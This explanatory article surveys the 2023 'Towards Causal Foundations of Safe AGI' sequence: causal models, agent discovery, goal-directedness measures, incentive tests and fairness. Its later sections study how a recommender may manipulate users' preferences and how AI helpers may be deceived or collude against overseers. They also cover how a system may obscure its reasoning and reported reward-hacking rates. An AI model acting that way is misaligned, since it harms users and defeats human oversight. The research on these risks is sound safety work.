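# "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI": Causal Models as a Common Framework for AI Alignment

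## What the 2023 sequence claims, and the causal models it rests on

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of five posts published between 12 June and 21 July 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Its writers belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members work at Google DeepMind and several universities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The group proposes that a single mathematical tool, the causal model, can clarify many of the problems such systems would raise. A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which others, and a rule for how each variable responds to its influences. The group takes its version from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

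Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the group in late 2020, according to an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Carey worked. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls conversations with Everitt in 2019 about whether Pearl's models might be relevant to AI safety. Ten days after the last post, the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed thirteen group members at seven institutions.

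In the first post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues start with agents, systems that act as if they were trying to steer the world in some direction. They want a theory of agents partly because an AI system with the wrong goals might resist being redirected, unlike other hazards such as an asteroid heading for Earth. They also worry that people will lose agency as they hand decisions to machines, and they think artificial agents might one day matter morally for their own sake.

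The group promised to cover six topics: agency, incentives, misspecification (a training objective that fails to capture what its designers wanted), generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). After an introduction and a primer on causality, *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, covered the first topic. The next post covered incentives. The last, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, discussed systems that optimise their objective without doing the intended task. A planned sixth post, on generalisation, never appeared.

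### Three readings of the thesis

The claim that safe AGI needs causal foundations can mean several things, and the group's writings support different versions in different places.

The most modest claim is that causality gives people a precise language for describing AI systems. Everitt wrote in the comments under the second post that the group was "mostly using causality as a descriptive language". *Discovering Agents*, an earlier DeepMind post by some of the same people, is more ambitious. It says that causal influence diagrams, the group's models of agents, "aim to be a unified theory of how design decisions create incentives". But this claim is also about what a diagram lets designers notice. Such a language is useful if drawing the diagram exposes a risk that engineers would otherwise miss, even if some other notation could have exposed the same risk.

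A much stronger version is that nobody can define certain safety concepts without causality. In the second post, the group lists influence, response, agency, intent, fairness, harm and manipulation, and writes that they "cannot be grasped without a causal model of the world". Everitt and colleagues go through a similar list in the first post, where fairness, for example, depends on whether an applicant's gender or race influences a hiring decision. The claim is close to true by definition for influence and response, but not for fairness. Carey recounts that some of the earliest fairness criteria, such as demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups), were purely statistical, and that causal criteria came later. The statistical criteria may be bad ones, but saying "cannot" assumes this without arguing for it. Carey more carefully writes that notions of controllability,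 like fairness, "often have a causal character".

Goals are a further exception. A reader of the first post pointed out that preferences were missing from the list and asked what had happened to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational preference. Everitt replied that preferences obviously matter, but that they were left out because he was not sure they are inherently causal. This is an important limit on the thesis. Everitt and colleagues call a system goal-directed when its goals cause its behaviour, so a causal account covers how a goal leads to behaviour but still needs a separate account of the goal itself.

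Another claim is that a capable AI agent must itself contain a causal model of its surroundings. The Causal Incentives Working Group has put this more strongly over time. In the first post, Everitt and colleagues write only that robust generalisation is "much easier for agents with a causal model of their environment". The group's website now describes a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Everitt as showing that such a model "is necessary for robust generalisation under distributional shifts", meaning differences between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it acts in. Whether this is true is a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on the claims about language and definitions. A causal diagram can accurately describe a system that has no causal model of its own, such as a thermostat.

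### Seeing and doing

The second post uses a lawn as its running example. The variable S is whether the sprinkler is on today, and G is whether the grass is green tomorrow. The group draws an arrow from S to G because intervening to turn the sprinkler on would change the chance of green grass, whereas making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today. A causal Bayesian network consists of a graph of such arrows, with no loops, and a probability rule for each variable given its direct causes. In this example, the rules are P(on) = 0.3, P(green | on) = 1 and P(green | off) = 0.3.

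Multiplying the probabilities in the rules gives the probability of every combination. The probability that the sprinkler is on and the grass is green is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The probability that the sprinkler is off is split between green grass, at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and grass that isn't green, at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The total probability of green grass is therefore 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51, so a neighbour who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.30 / 0.51, or about 59%.

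Now suppose the neighbour paints the grass green. This is an intervention, written do(G = green). It replaces the rule for G with one under which G is always green. The rule for the sprinkler does not change, so the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 30%.

The neighbour could not have learned this from the table of combinations alone. The same numbers can be split into a rule for the grass (green 51% of the time) and a rule for the sprinkler given the grass (on 59% of the time if the grass is green, never otherwise). Read causally, with the arrow running from grass to sprinkler, this version implies that painting the lawn green raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 59%, and that turning on the sprinkler leaves the grass green only 51% of the time. Both versions fit every passive observation of the lawn equally well and differ only in the direction of the arrow.

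Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general form of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They distinguish questions about seeing, doing and imagining, and show that data of one kind almost never settle questions of the next kind up. A causal graph supplies part of the missing information, and it encodes a lot. Everitt pointed out in the comments that a causal Bayesian network amounts to a separate probability distribution for every possible combination of interventions. Two yes-or-no variables give nine distributions, because each variable can be left alone, forced to yes or forced to no, and twenty variables give about 3.5 billion.

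### Are all correlations causal?

The group also asserts in the second post that all statistical correlations are ultimately due to causal influences. It infers that any set of variables has an underlying causal Bayesian network, though the modeller may have to add variables, such as unmeasured common causes. The assertion resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one influences the other or they share a common cause.

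One reader called it a "blisteringly hot take" and offered a counterexample of two identical programs running at opposite ends of the universe, whose outputs match although neither affects the other. Richens, a co-author of the post, replied that deterministic programs are not correlated in the statistical sense. If the first always outputs a and the second always outputs b, then P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b) = 1, so the outputs are independent. If both programs instead read out the same random string, someone had to flip coins and send the results to both, and the coin flips are the common cause.

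*Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* gives other counterexamples. In one, the Moon is drifting away from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way, so the two distances have a large negative correlation. Richens's approach handles this case too, since successive readings of a steadily changing quantity are not independent samples. Control systems are harder to handle because their causal relationships run in loops, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow.

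Selected samples are a cleaner test. With the same numbers for the lawn, suppose that the grass turns green without the sprinkler only when it rains, which happens 30% of the time whether or not the sprinkler is on. A photographer takes pictures only of green lawns. In these pictures, it always rained if the sprinkler is off, but only 30% of the time if it is on. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore strongly correlated in the photographs, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause. The correlation arises because the photographer selected for green grass, which is an effect of both.

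So the assertion is false if it means the same as Reichenbach's principle. Richens's looser claim, that some causal model always describes the data, still holds. A model with rain, sprinkler, grass and a rule for which lawns get into the album describes the photographs, but the modeller has to know about the rule. A modeller who instead added a hidden common cause, the kind of extra variable the group mentions, could fit the photographs perfectly but would wrongly expect the same correlation in lawns at large. The false assertion barely affects the rest of the sequence, where the analyst mostly draws the graph from knowledge of the system, but it would matter a lot to anyone hoping to infer the graph from data.

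### What would have happened

The group holds that harm, intent, fairness and measures of an AI system's impact all depend on counterfactual questions, such as whether a lawn that turned green after the sprinkler ran would have turned green without the watering.

A causal Bayesian network can leave such questions open. Suppose lawns turn green half the time whether or not anyone waters them. Perhaps half the lawns have good soil and the sprinkler makes no difference. Or perhaps half are dry plots that turn green only with water, and half are boggy plots that turn green only without it. In both cases, an experimenter who waters lawns at random will find that 50% of the watered lawns and 50% of the unwatered ones are green. But a particular lawn that is watered and green would have been green without water in the first case and not in the second.

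Structural causal models fill this gap. Bareinboim and colleagues define one as having four parts: background variables determined by factors outside the model, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that sets its value from its direct causes and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, and their values determine everything else in the model.

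For the lawn, the group makes rain the background variable, with probability 30%. The sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. (These are new assumptions. The sprinkler now runs 70% of the time, and the grass is always green unless someone interferes.) The answer then takes three steps:

1. Update the background variable. The sprinkler is on, and it is never on in the rain, so the probability of rain drops from 30% to 0%.
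2. Intervene. Replace the sprinkler's rule with one that keeps it off, and carry over the updated belief about rain.
3. Predict. With no rain and no sprinkler, the probability of green grass is 0.

So the sprinkler made the difference. Related questions have different answers in the same model. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer with certainty that it is raining and so the grass is green. But if they turn the sprinkler off themselves without knowing whether it is raining, the grass will be green 30% of the time.

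Structural causal models are harder to specify than the simpler ones because they require exact deterministic rules, which people rarely know. They also handle only counterfactuals in which an intervention makes the difference. In ordinary speech, someone might reason backwards ("if the sprinkler had been off, that would have been because it was raining, so the grass would have been green"), but a structural causal model does not support that kind of reasoning. Some statisticians distrust counterfactuals altogether, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite Philip Dawid as a sceptic about whether they are meaningful at all. That doubt is serious for the group because its accounts of harm and intent rely on counterfactuals.

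### Adding decisions and goals

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal model by marking some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. In the group's example, the sprinkler becomes Mr Jones's decision, the greenness of the grass becomes his utility, and rain remains an ordinary chance variable. An arrow from rain to the sprinkler now means that he sees the weather before deciding.

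The diagram does not specify the rule Mr Jones uses to make his decision. He chooses a policy, a rule that determines what he does based on what he observes, and the diagram then becomes an ordinary causal Bayesian network. Turning the sprinkler on when it is dry is optimal, and what he does in the rain makes no difference, so several policies are equally good, including running the sprinkler whatever the weather.

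Agents also complicate interventions. If a neighbour secretly lays plastic turf on the lawn, Mr Jones will water it as usual. If he hears of the plan first, he can choose a new policy and not water it. To distinguish the two cases, the group adds mechanism nodes, which represent the rules that determine each variable's value. Its account of agency relies heavily on these nodes.

With more than one agent, the model becomes a causal game, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. In the group's example, birds that want grass seed can see only whether Mr Jones is watering, which he does more often after sowing. The graph shows directly that the watering affects the birds' utility only through their decision whether to come. In the game trees of ordinary game theory, this has to be worked out from the payoffs.

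Crossing the three kinds of question with the number of agents gives nine types of model:

| | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | Joint probability distribution | Causal Bayesian network | Structural causal model |
| One agent | Influence diagram | Causal influence diagram | Structural causal influence model |
| Several agents | Multi-agent influence diagram | Causal game | Structural causal game |

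### Who chooses the variables

All nine types begin with a list of variables that someone has to choose. In a comment on the second post, Gordon Seidoh Worley objected that the group had left out whoever makes this choice. Humans mostly divide the world into parts in the same way, he wrote, but an AI system may not. Everitt replied that the variables act as a reference frame. He argued that causality is objective in the sense that, once everyone agrees how to measure and set each variable, anyone who runs the same experiment will get the same results.

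Worley replied with the example of a sprinkler whose sensor should start the water whenever a violet cube is on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube, goes away for a week, and comes back to dead grass. The cube's paint was a fine mixture of red and blue, which looked violet to the owner but not to the sensor. Everitt accepted the point and said that the owner and the sensor were using different measurement procedures, and so measuring different variables. He thought that careful testing usually deals with the problem in practice, but that it might become serious with a superintelligent system. He denied that it counts against causality in particular, because it is just as hard to fix what words refer to in any language, formal or natural.

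An electrical example in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* supports both men. If a resistor is connected to a voltage supply, turning the supply's knob changes the voltage, which changes the current. With a current supply, the knob changes the current, which changes the voltage. Anyone can check this by experiment, but the arrow's direction depends on whether the modeller includes the supply, and the modeller still chooses which counterfactuals to cover.

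Putting every possible description into a single graph doesn't remove the need to choose between them either. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021), Garrabrant explains that a coarse variable (say, whether the grass is green) is a deterministic function of a finer one (its exact shade). He says the part of Pearl's theory he likes best doesn't allow variables related in this way. The part that does allow them is much worse for inferring causes from data.

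Everitt's reply is adequate if causality is only a descriptive language, since nobody expects a language to determine what it is used to describe. It works less well for the claim that capable agents must contain a causal model, because that claim is about the variables the agent itself uses to represent the world. An AI system could have an accurate causal model of the lawn in which no variable matches what its owner means by "violet".

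## How a causal graph identifies agents and their incentives

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram has to mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and a wrong label can make the analysis wrong. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes settling the labels by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

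### Testing a mouse

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice only with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right gives it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30.

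The arrows from D to X to U show what the mouse's choice affects, but not why the mouse makes it. To explain the choice, "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI" adds three mechanism nodes, which represent the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. Arrows run from the ice and cheese mechanisms to the policy. For example, if the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that knew this would go left.

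A mouse that didn't know the cheese had moved would go right as usual. "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI" therefore separates pre-policy interventions, which agents can take into account when choosing a policy, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for that. Only pre-policy interventions can reveal an agent. If the mouse plays the game many times, moving the cheese in every round is a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse can learn from earlier rounds. Moving it in just one round, after the mouse has settled into a habit, is a post-policy intervention.

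To find the arrows, an experimenter holds everything fixed except two nodes, varies one and checks whether the other responds. Further experiments show which variables the agent values for their own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, so the same test leaves the mouse still adapting to where the cheese is. The mouse stops doing so only if the experimenter disconnects its choice from its position, which makes the choice pointless. The experiments therefore identify the mouse's choice, D, as a decision and getting the cheese, U, as its utility.

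The team proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, some of them demanding. For instance, every agent must act optimally in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Another assumption excludes cases such as a human and a robot that share one utility, which the procedure would label as a single agent. A co-author acknowledged in online comments that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and sees the main value in knowing what experiment would settle the question in principle.

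The definition also gives surprising results for some familiar systems. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal), the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. This is awkward for safety, where people mostly worry about the finished system. The result may not apply to language models, though, because they can still learn some things from their prompts, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in the third post.

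### Which variables are mechanisms?

Readers objected in the comments that someone must sort the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms before using the procedure, and that the formalism has no rule for doing this. One example was whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. An author replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different environment, so the agency behind the reflex belongs to evolution, much as the thermostat's belongs to its designers.

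To explain how to distinguish ordinary variables from mechanisms, the author pointed to an appendix about an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on what happened in round one. The modeller removes round one's choice and reward from the graph and merges each round-one rule with its round-two counterpart, which leaves an arrow from the rule for the reward to the policy. On this view, ordinary variables take new values every round, and mechanisms are the rules that persist across rounds.

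This works well for systems that train on many similar rounds, but less well for agents that reflect, because, as one reader pointed out, a person can change policy after a single event. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the original paper, later made the objection themselves. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) write that the earlier paper left the notion of a mechanism "undefined". They add that a modeller can draw essentially the same mouse example with or without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent only when the nodes are included.

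The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. The DeepMind team gives the example of a thermometer. If the graph contains the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, then the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. Each graph is a reasonable description, so a variable is a decision only relative to the set of variables chosen.

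### Measuring goal-directedness

In the third post, MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list eight dimensions: degrees of freedom, influence, four aspects of adaptation (speed, effectiveness, robustness and how easily the agent can take on new goals), coherence and self-preservation. They then add separation from the environment and perception of it. One system can exceed another on some dimensions and fall short on others. For example, they write that the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer degrees of freedom. They leave open how to combine the dimensions and whether some follow from others.

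The 2024 paper by MacDermott and colleagues instead measures goal-directedness with a single number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and doesn't use mechanism nodes. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. To calculate MEG for a given utility function, they find the most random policy for each level of expected utility the system could achieve. They then pick the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform random guess.

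Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a 50/50 prediction has ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 for anything it cannot influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the basic measure does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

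The team also tested MEG on a simulated 4 × 10 grid in which wind pushes an agent towards a cliff. An agent that acted randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the programmed reward. The score fell to 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 70%. In another experiment, the team widened the goal from one square to four, which made the task easier and success weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. The score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, though it was lower still, 16.8, with three squares.

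MEG still depends on the choice of variables. Given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. MEG also describes behaviour only under the observed conditions, so a system that is optimal by accident can score as high as one that would adapt if conditions changed. The rock example was meant to prevent this confusion.

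For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

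If random play builds a 15 cm tower, the model builds a 17 cm one, and full use of the model's abilities would build an 18 cm one, the score is 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm figure, the researchers test each ability separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks. The researchers first record the model's errors when it only has to estimate one block's height, then simulate which blocks it would choose with errors of that size.

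The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not close the gap. The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait.

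Newer systems have long overtaken these models, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as one learned in training to keep answers short. The test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but many of safety researchers' concerns are about goals that nobody put there.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes meant to read goal-relevant information from a model's internal activations. The language model agent it tested coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

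### Four kinds of incentive

Once the graph includes decisions and utilities, it can show what an agent might want to know or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines four concepts and gives a test for each that uses only the graph's arrows. In the fourth post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues apply these concepts to an example in which Mr Jones sees a weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to run the sprinkler. The weather influences both the forecast and the grass. Suppose that the grass also gets water from the ground, and that Mr Jones can't observe this groundwater or affect it with the sprinkler.

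A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding would let Mr Jones achieve higher expected utility. The test is to add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one, and check whether any path carries information from the variable to the utility, given his decision and everything else he observes. Information can flow along an arrow in either direction. Knowing a variable in the middle of a chain blocks the flow, while knowing a common effect allows it, as in the photographs of green lawns. The forecast passes the test because it gives information about the weather. The newspaper fails because it is connected to the grass only through Mr Jones's decision.

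There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on it, so that some intervention on the variable after the policy is chosen would change what Mr Jones does. To test for one, the analyst deletes the arrows into the decision from useless observations, such as the newspaper, and looks for a path that follows the arrows from the variable to the decision. The weather and the forecast both have such a path, so they pass the test. In the post, Everitt and colleagues write that the decision "will not respond" to the newspaper. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the newspaper. If several policies tie, Mr Jones could follow one that doesn't.

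A variable has *value of control* for Mr Jones if he could do better by choosing the variable's rule himself. The test is whether the same trimmed graph has a forward path from the variable to the utility. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, the groundwater and the grass. He would also like to control the forecast, in the sense of making it more accurate.

An *instrumental control incentive* applies only to variables he can influence. The formal definition splits his decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects expected utility. In symbols, under every optimal policy, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] given what he has observed, where X_d is the value X would take under an alternative decision d. The test is whether a forward path runs from the decision through X to the utility.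 Only the grass passes, but a soil moisture node between the sprinkler and the grass would pass too.

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Forecast | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | No |
| Groundwater | Possible | No | Possible | No |
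| Grass | Not applicable | No | Possible | Possible |

The table uses the word "possible" because whether an incentive is present depends on the numbers as well as the arrows. In the earlier version of the example, where either rain or the sprinkler is enough to turn the grass green, Mr Jones can water every day, so the forecast doesn't help him. Suppose instead that the graph is the same but the grass turns green only with exactly one of the two, and that it rains 30% of the time. Without a forecast, his best policy is to water every day, which gives green grass 70% of the time. A perfect forecast raises this to 100%.

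Everitt and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* that if a variable fails a test, the incentive is absent whatever numbers are assigned to the graph, and that for any graph that passes, the incentive exists under some assignment of numbers. Failing a test is therefore more informative than passing. The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is or whether an agent responds to a variable appropriately. These limits matter for the tests' main uses, in hiring, content recommendation and shutdown.

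The fourth post is inconsistent about how many of these incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. Everitt and colleagues say "some" at the start, but in their conclusion they say they have argued this for "most" types, and they leave the question of which incentives strictly need a causal model to future research. "Some" is the safer claim, because *Agent Incentives* notes that the results on value of information hold even if the arrows aren't causal. Mr Jones can use a forecast that merely correlates with the weather, but he can't work out what is worth controlling from correlations alone.

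### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

All of these tests describe optimal policies, and a trained system may not have one. Many alignment researchers know this objection as the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". A theorem in reinforcement learning shows that repeated improvement leads to the reward-maximising policy, but it assumes that each step picks the best action in every state, and real training never visits most states. One commenter's example was that a person can decline cocaine because they foresee that trying it would change their behaviour in a way that increases the reward their brain produces.

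The objection limits what analysts can conclude from a graph. A path from the decision through users' opinions to the reward means that training may favour manipulation, but not that the trained system will manipulate anyone. The absence of such a path does not rule out manipulation either, because the system may have learned a different goal in training. Even an optimal policy can change a variable as a side effect, and Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that such side effects do not count as instrumental control incentives.

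In the fourth post, Everitt and colleagues make a more modest claim, which the objection does not refute. They describe incentives as "some key forces that shape agent behaviour", and a footnote mentions others, including computational constraints and the choice of learning algorithm. On that reading, a graph shows what training tends to reward, and researchers have to test the system to find out what it learned.

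### Several decisions, several agents

The tests also assume a single decision. The fourth post describes two workarounds for settings with more than one. An analyst can assume that all the other decisions follow fixed policies, but real policies adapt. For example, an adversary who knows that Mr Jones has better information may behave more cautiously, which can even leave Mr Jones worse off. Alternatively, the analyst can treat an agent's whole policy as one decision, but this works only with a single agent and doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to.

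Mechanisms that adapt can make a causal graph misleading even when there is only one agent. The DeepMind team showed that a published diagram of a content recommender supports opposite conclusions depending on how the designers built the recommender's model of the user. The team concluded that analysts can trust the graphical tests only if no mechanism except the agents' policies responds to other mechanisms.

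The single-agent test for incentives can miss control that two agents exert together, as in the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility is the accuracy of those predictions. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction, and its utility is that prediction. No path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to the actor's utility, and none runs from the critic's predictions to the state, so by the single-agent test neither has an instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet together they steer the state towards higher reward, because the critic's policy adapts to how the world works and the actor's policy adapts to the critic's.

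If the modeller leaves out the critic and draws only action, state and reward, the expected incentive appears. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, work out when it is legitimate to merge agents this way. They call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. To formalise this, they compare a game between several agents with a single-agent model, using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully captures a more detailed one. They use this comparison to resolve the actor-critic puzzle and to measure how far different voting systems turn a group of voters into a single agent.

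Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. With their definition, researchers could look for such an agent without needing to find its goal in any one member. But the definition, like MEG, relies on successful prediction, so a group that looked like a single agent in testing might stop acting like one in new conditions.

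## Unfair decisions, reward hacking, deception and shutdown

Designers can use the incentive tests to check, before they build a system, whether its training objective may reward something they don't want. Unfair decisions are a useful first case. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can introduce unfairness that was not in its training data, even when it predicts as well as its inputs allow. People usually blame unfair decisions on unfair training data, so they may not look for this second source.

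### Unfair predictions from fair data

One of their examples is a model that predicts whether students will pass the final exam of a music course, using only an earlier test. Half the men and half the women have high musical aptitude. In the final exam, 95% of high-aptitude students pass and 5% of the rest, so men and women pass equally often. The earlier test is biased, though. Every high-aptitude man passes it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. (Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass.)

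The model's best prediction is a 0.905 chance of passing the final for students who passed the earlier test, and a 0.095 chance for those who failed it. Women fail the earlier test more often, so their average prediction is 0.48, against 0.52 for men, although half of each group will pass the final. Ashurst and colleagues define *introduced total variation* as the size of the gap between groups in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the real outcomes. Here it is 0.04 − 0 = 0.04.

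They also prove which graphs allow this. The model must have a feature that helps to predict the outcome and is statistically connected to the sensitive attribute, here gender. If the training objective rewards accurate probabilities, as squared error does, the attribute must also be something the model doesn't receive but that would improve its predictions. This is the value of information criterion applied to gender. Failing the earlier test is weaker evidence of low aptitude in a woman than in a man, but the model can't distinguish women from men.

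The remedy is therefore to give the model each student's gender, contrary to the common advice to hide the sensitive attribute. The prediction for women who failed the earlier test then rises to 0.14, and the gap between men and women disappears. The prediction for women who passed it drops slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903.

The remedy can fail when the model must give a yes-or-no answer. In another example, 80% of male applicants have maths degrees and 80% of female applicants have statistics degrees, and 51% of mathematicians pass a hiring test, against 49% of statisticians. Men's and women's pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that must answer "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, so it predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Adding gender wouldn't improve the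 predictions, because the model already has the degree and gender gives no further information about the result.

As with the other incentive tests, a graph that meets the conditions makes the problem possible but not certain. Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models that met the conditions. The introduced gap exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models with yes-or-no scoring and 16% of the models that rewarded accurate probabilities.

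The paper notes that ordinary statistical networks, without causal arrows, would support the same results, which counts against the group's claim that nobody can grasp fairness without a causal model. Causality matters more when an auditor wants to know how gender affects a score. Suppose human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. A model given only the degree learns to score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because most mathematicians are men and most statisticians are women. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now marks down everyone with a statistics degree. The effect of gender that passes through the degree rises from zero in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's.

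### A recommender that can influence its user

Unlike the music example, where the model lacked information, reward hacking comes from a fault in the reward itself, which lets a system score well without doing the task its designers intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both from 2025. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed reward hacking on up to 73% of the tasks a model passed on one coding benchmark, but the rates for the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models were 11% and 0%.

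The main example in the fifth post is a content recommender that learns from users' likes. Users have to see an item before rating it, and seeing it can change their mood and preferences. This creates a causal path from the recommender's decision through the user's preferences to its reward, so the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on those preferences. Ward and colleagues point out that this incentive can arise even in a single interaction, although it is stronger over longer ones.

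One proposed solution is scalable oversight, in which a helper AI advises the human on what feedback to give. It might point out an error in a credible-looking summary or warn of an attempt at manipulation. But the causal path through the human's preferences remains, and the system may now have an incentive to deceive the helper too. The two AIs could also collude. Ward and colleagues think this could happen even if both cared only about the current interaction, provided the helper chose its whole policy by considering how the other system would adapt to it. An agent following functional decision theory, a proposed alternative to standard decision theory, would choose in roughly this way.

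Another proposal is to base feedback on the system's internal workings, so that a human who finds a plan to deceive can lower the reward. Ward and colleagues use mechanism nodes to identify which variable is the decision. If the human rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internals, but the way behaviour follows from the internals would stay the same. The internals are therefore the decision. A path runs from them through the human's interpretation to the feedback, so the system may have an incentive to obscure its reasoning.

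Oversight can still be useful. The graphical test gives the same result for an excellent helper and a hopeless one, since both leave the path in place. In practice, a lot depends on whether fooling the human becomes harder than doing the task well, which the graph doesn't show.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose changing what the system optimises. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A path-specific objective scores each action a as if the delicate variable Z had the value Z_d that it would have under some default action d, so the score is E[U(a, Z_d)].

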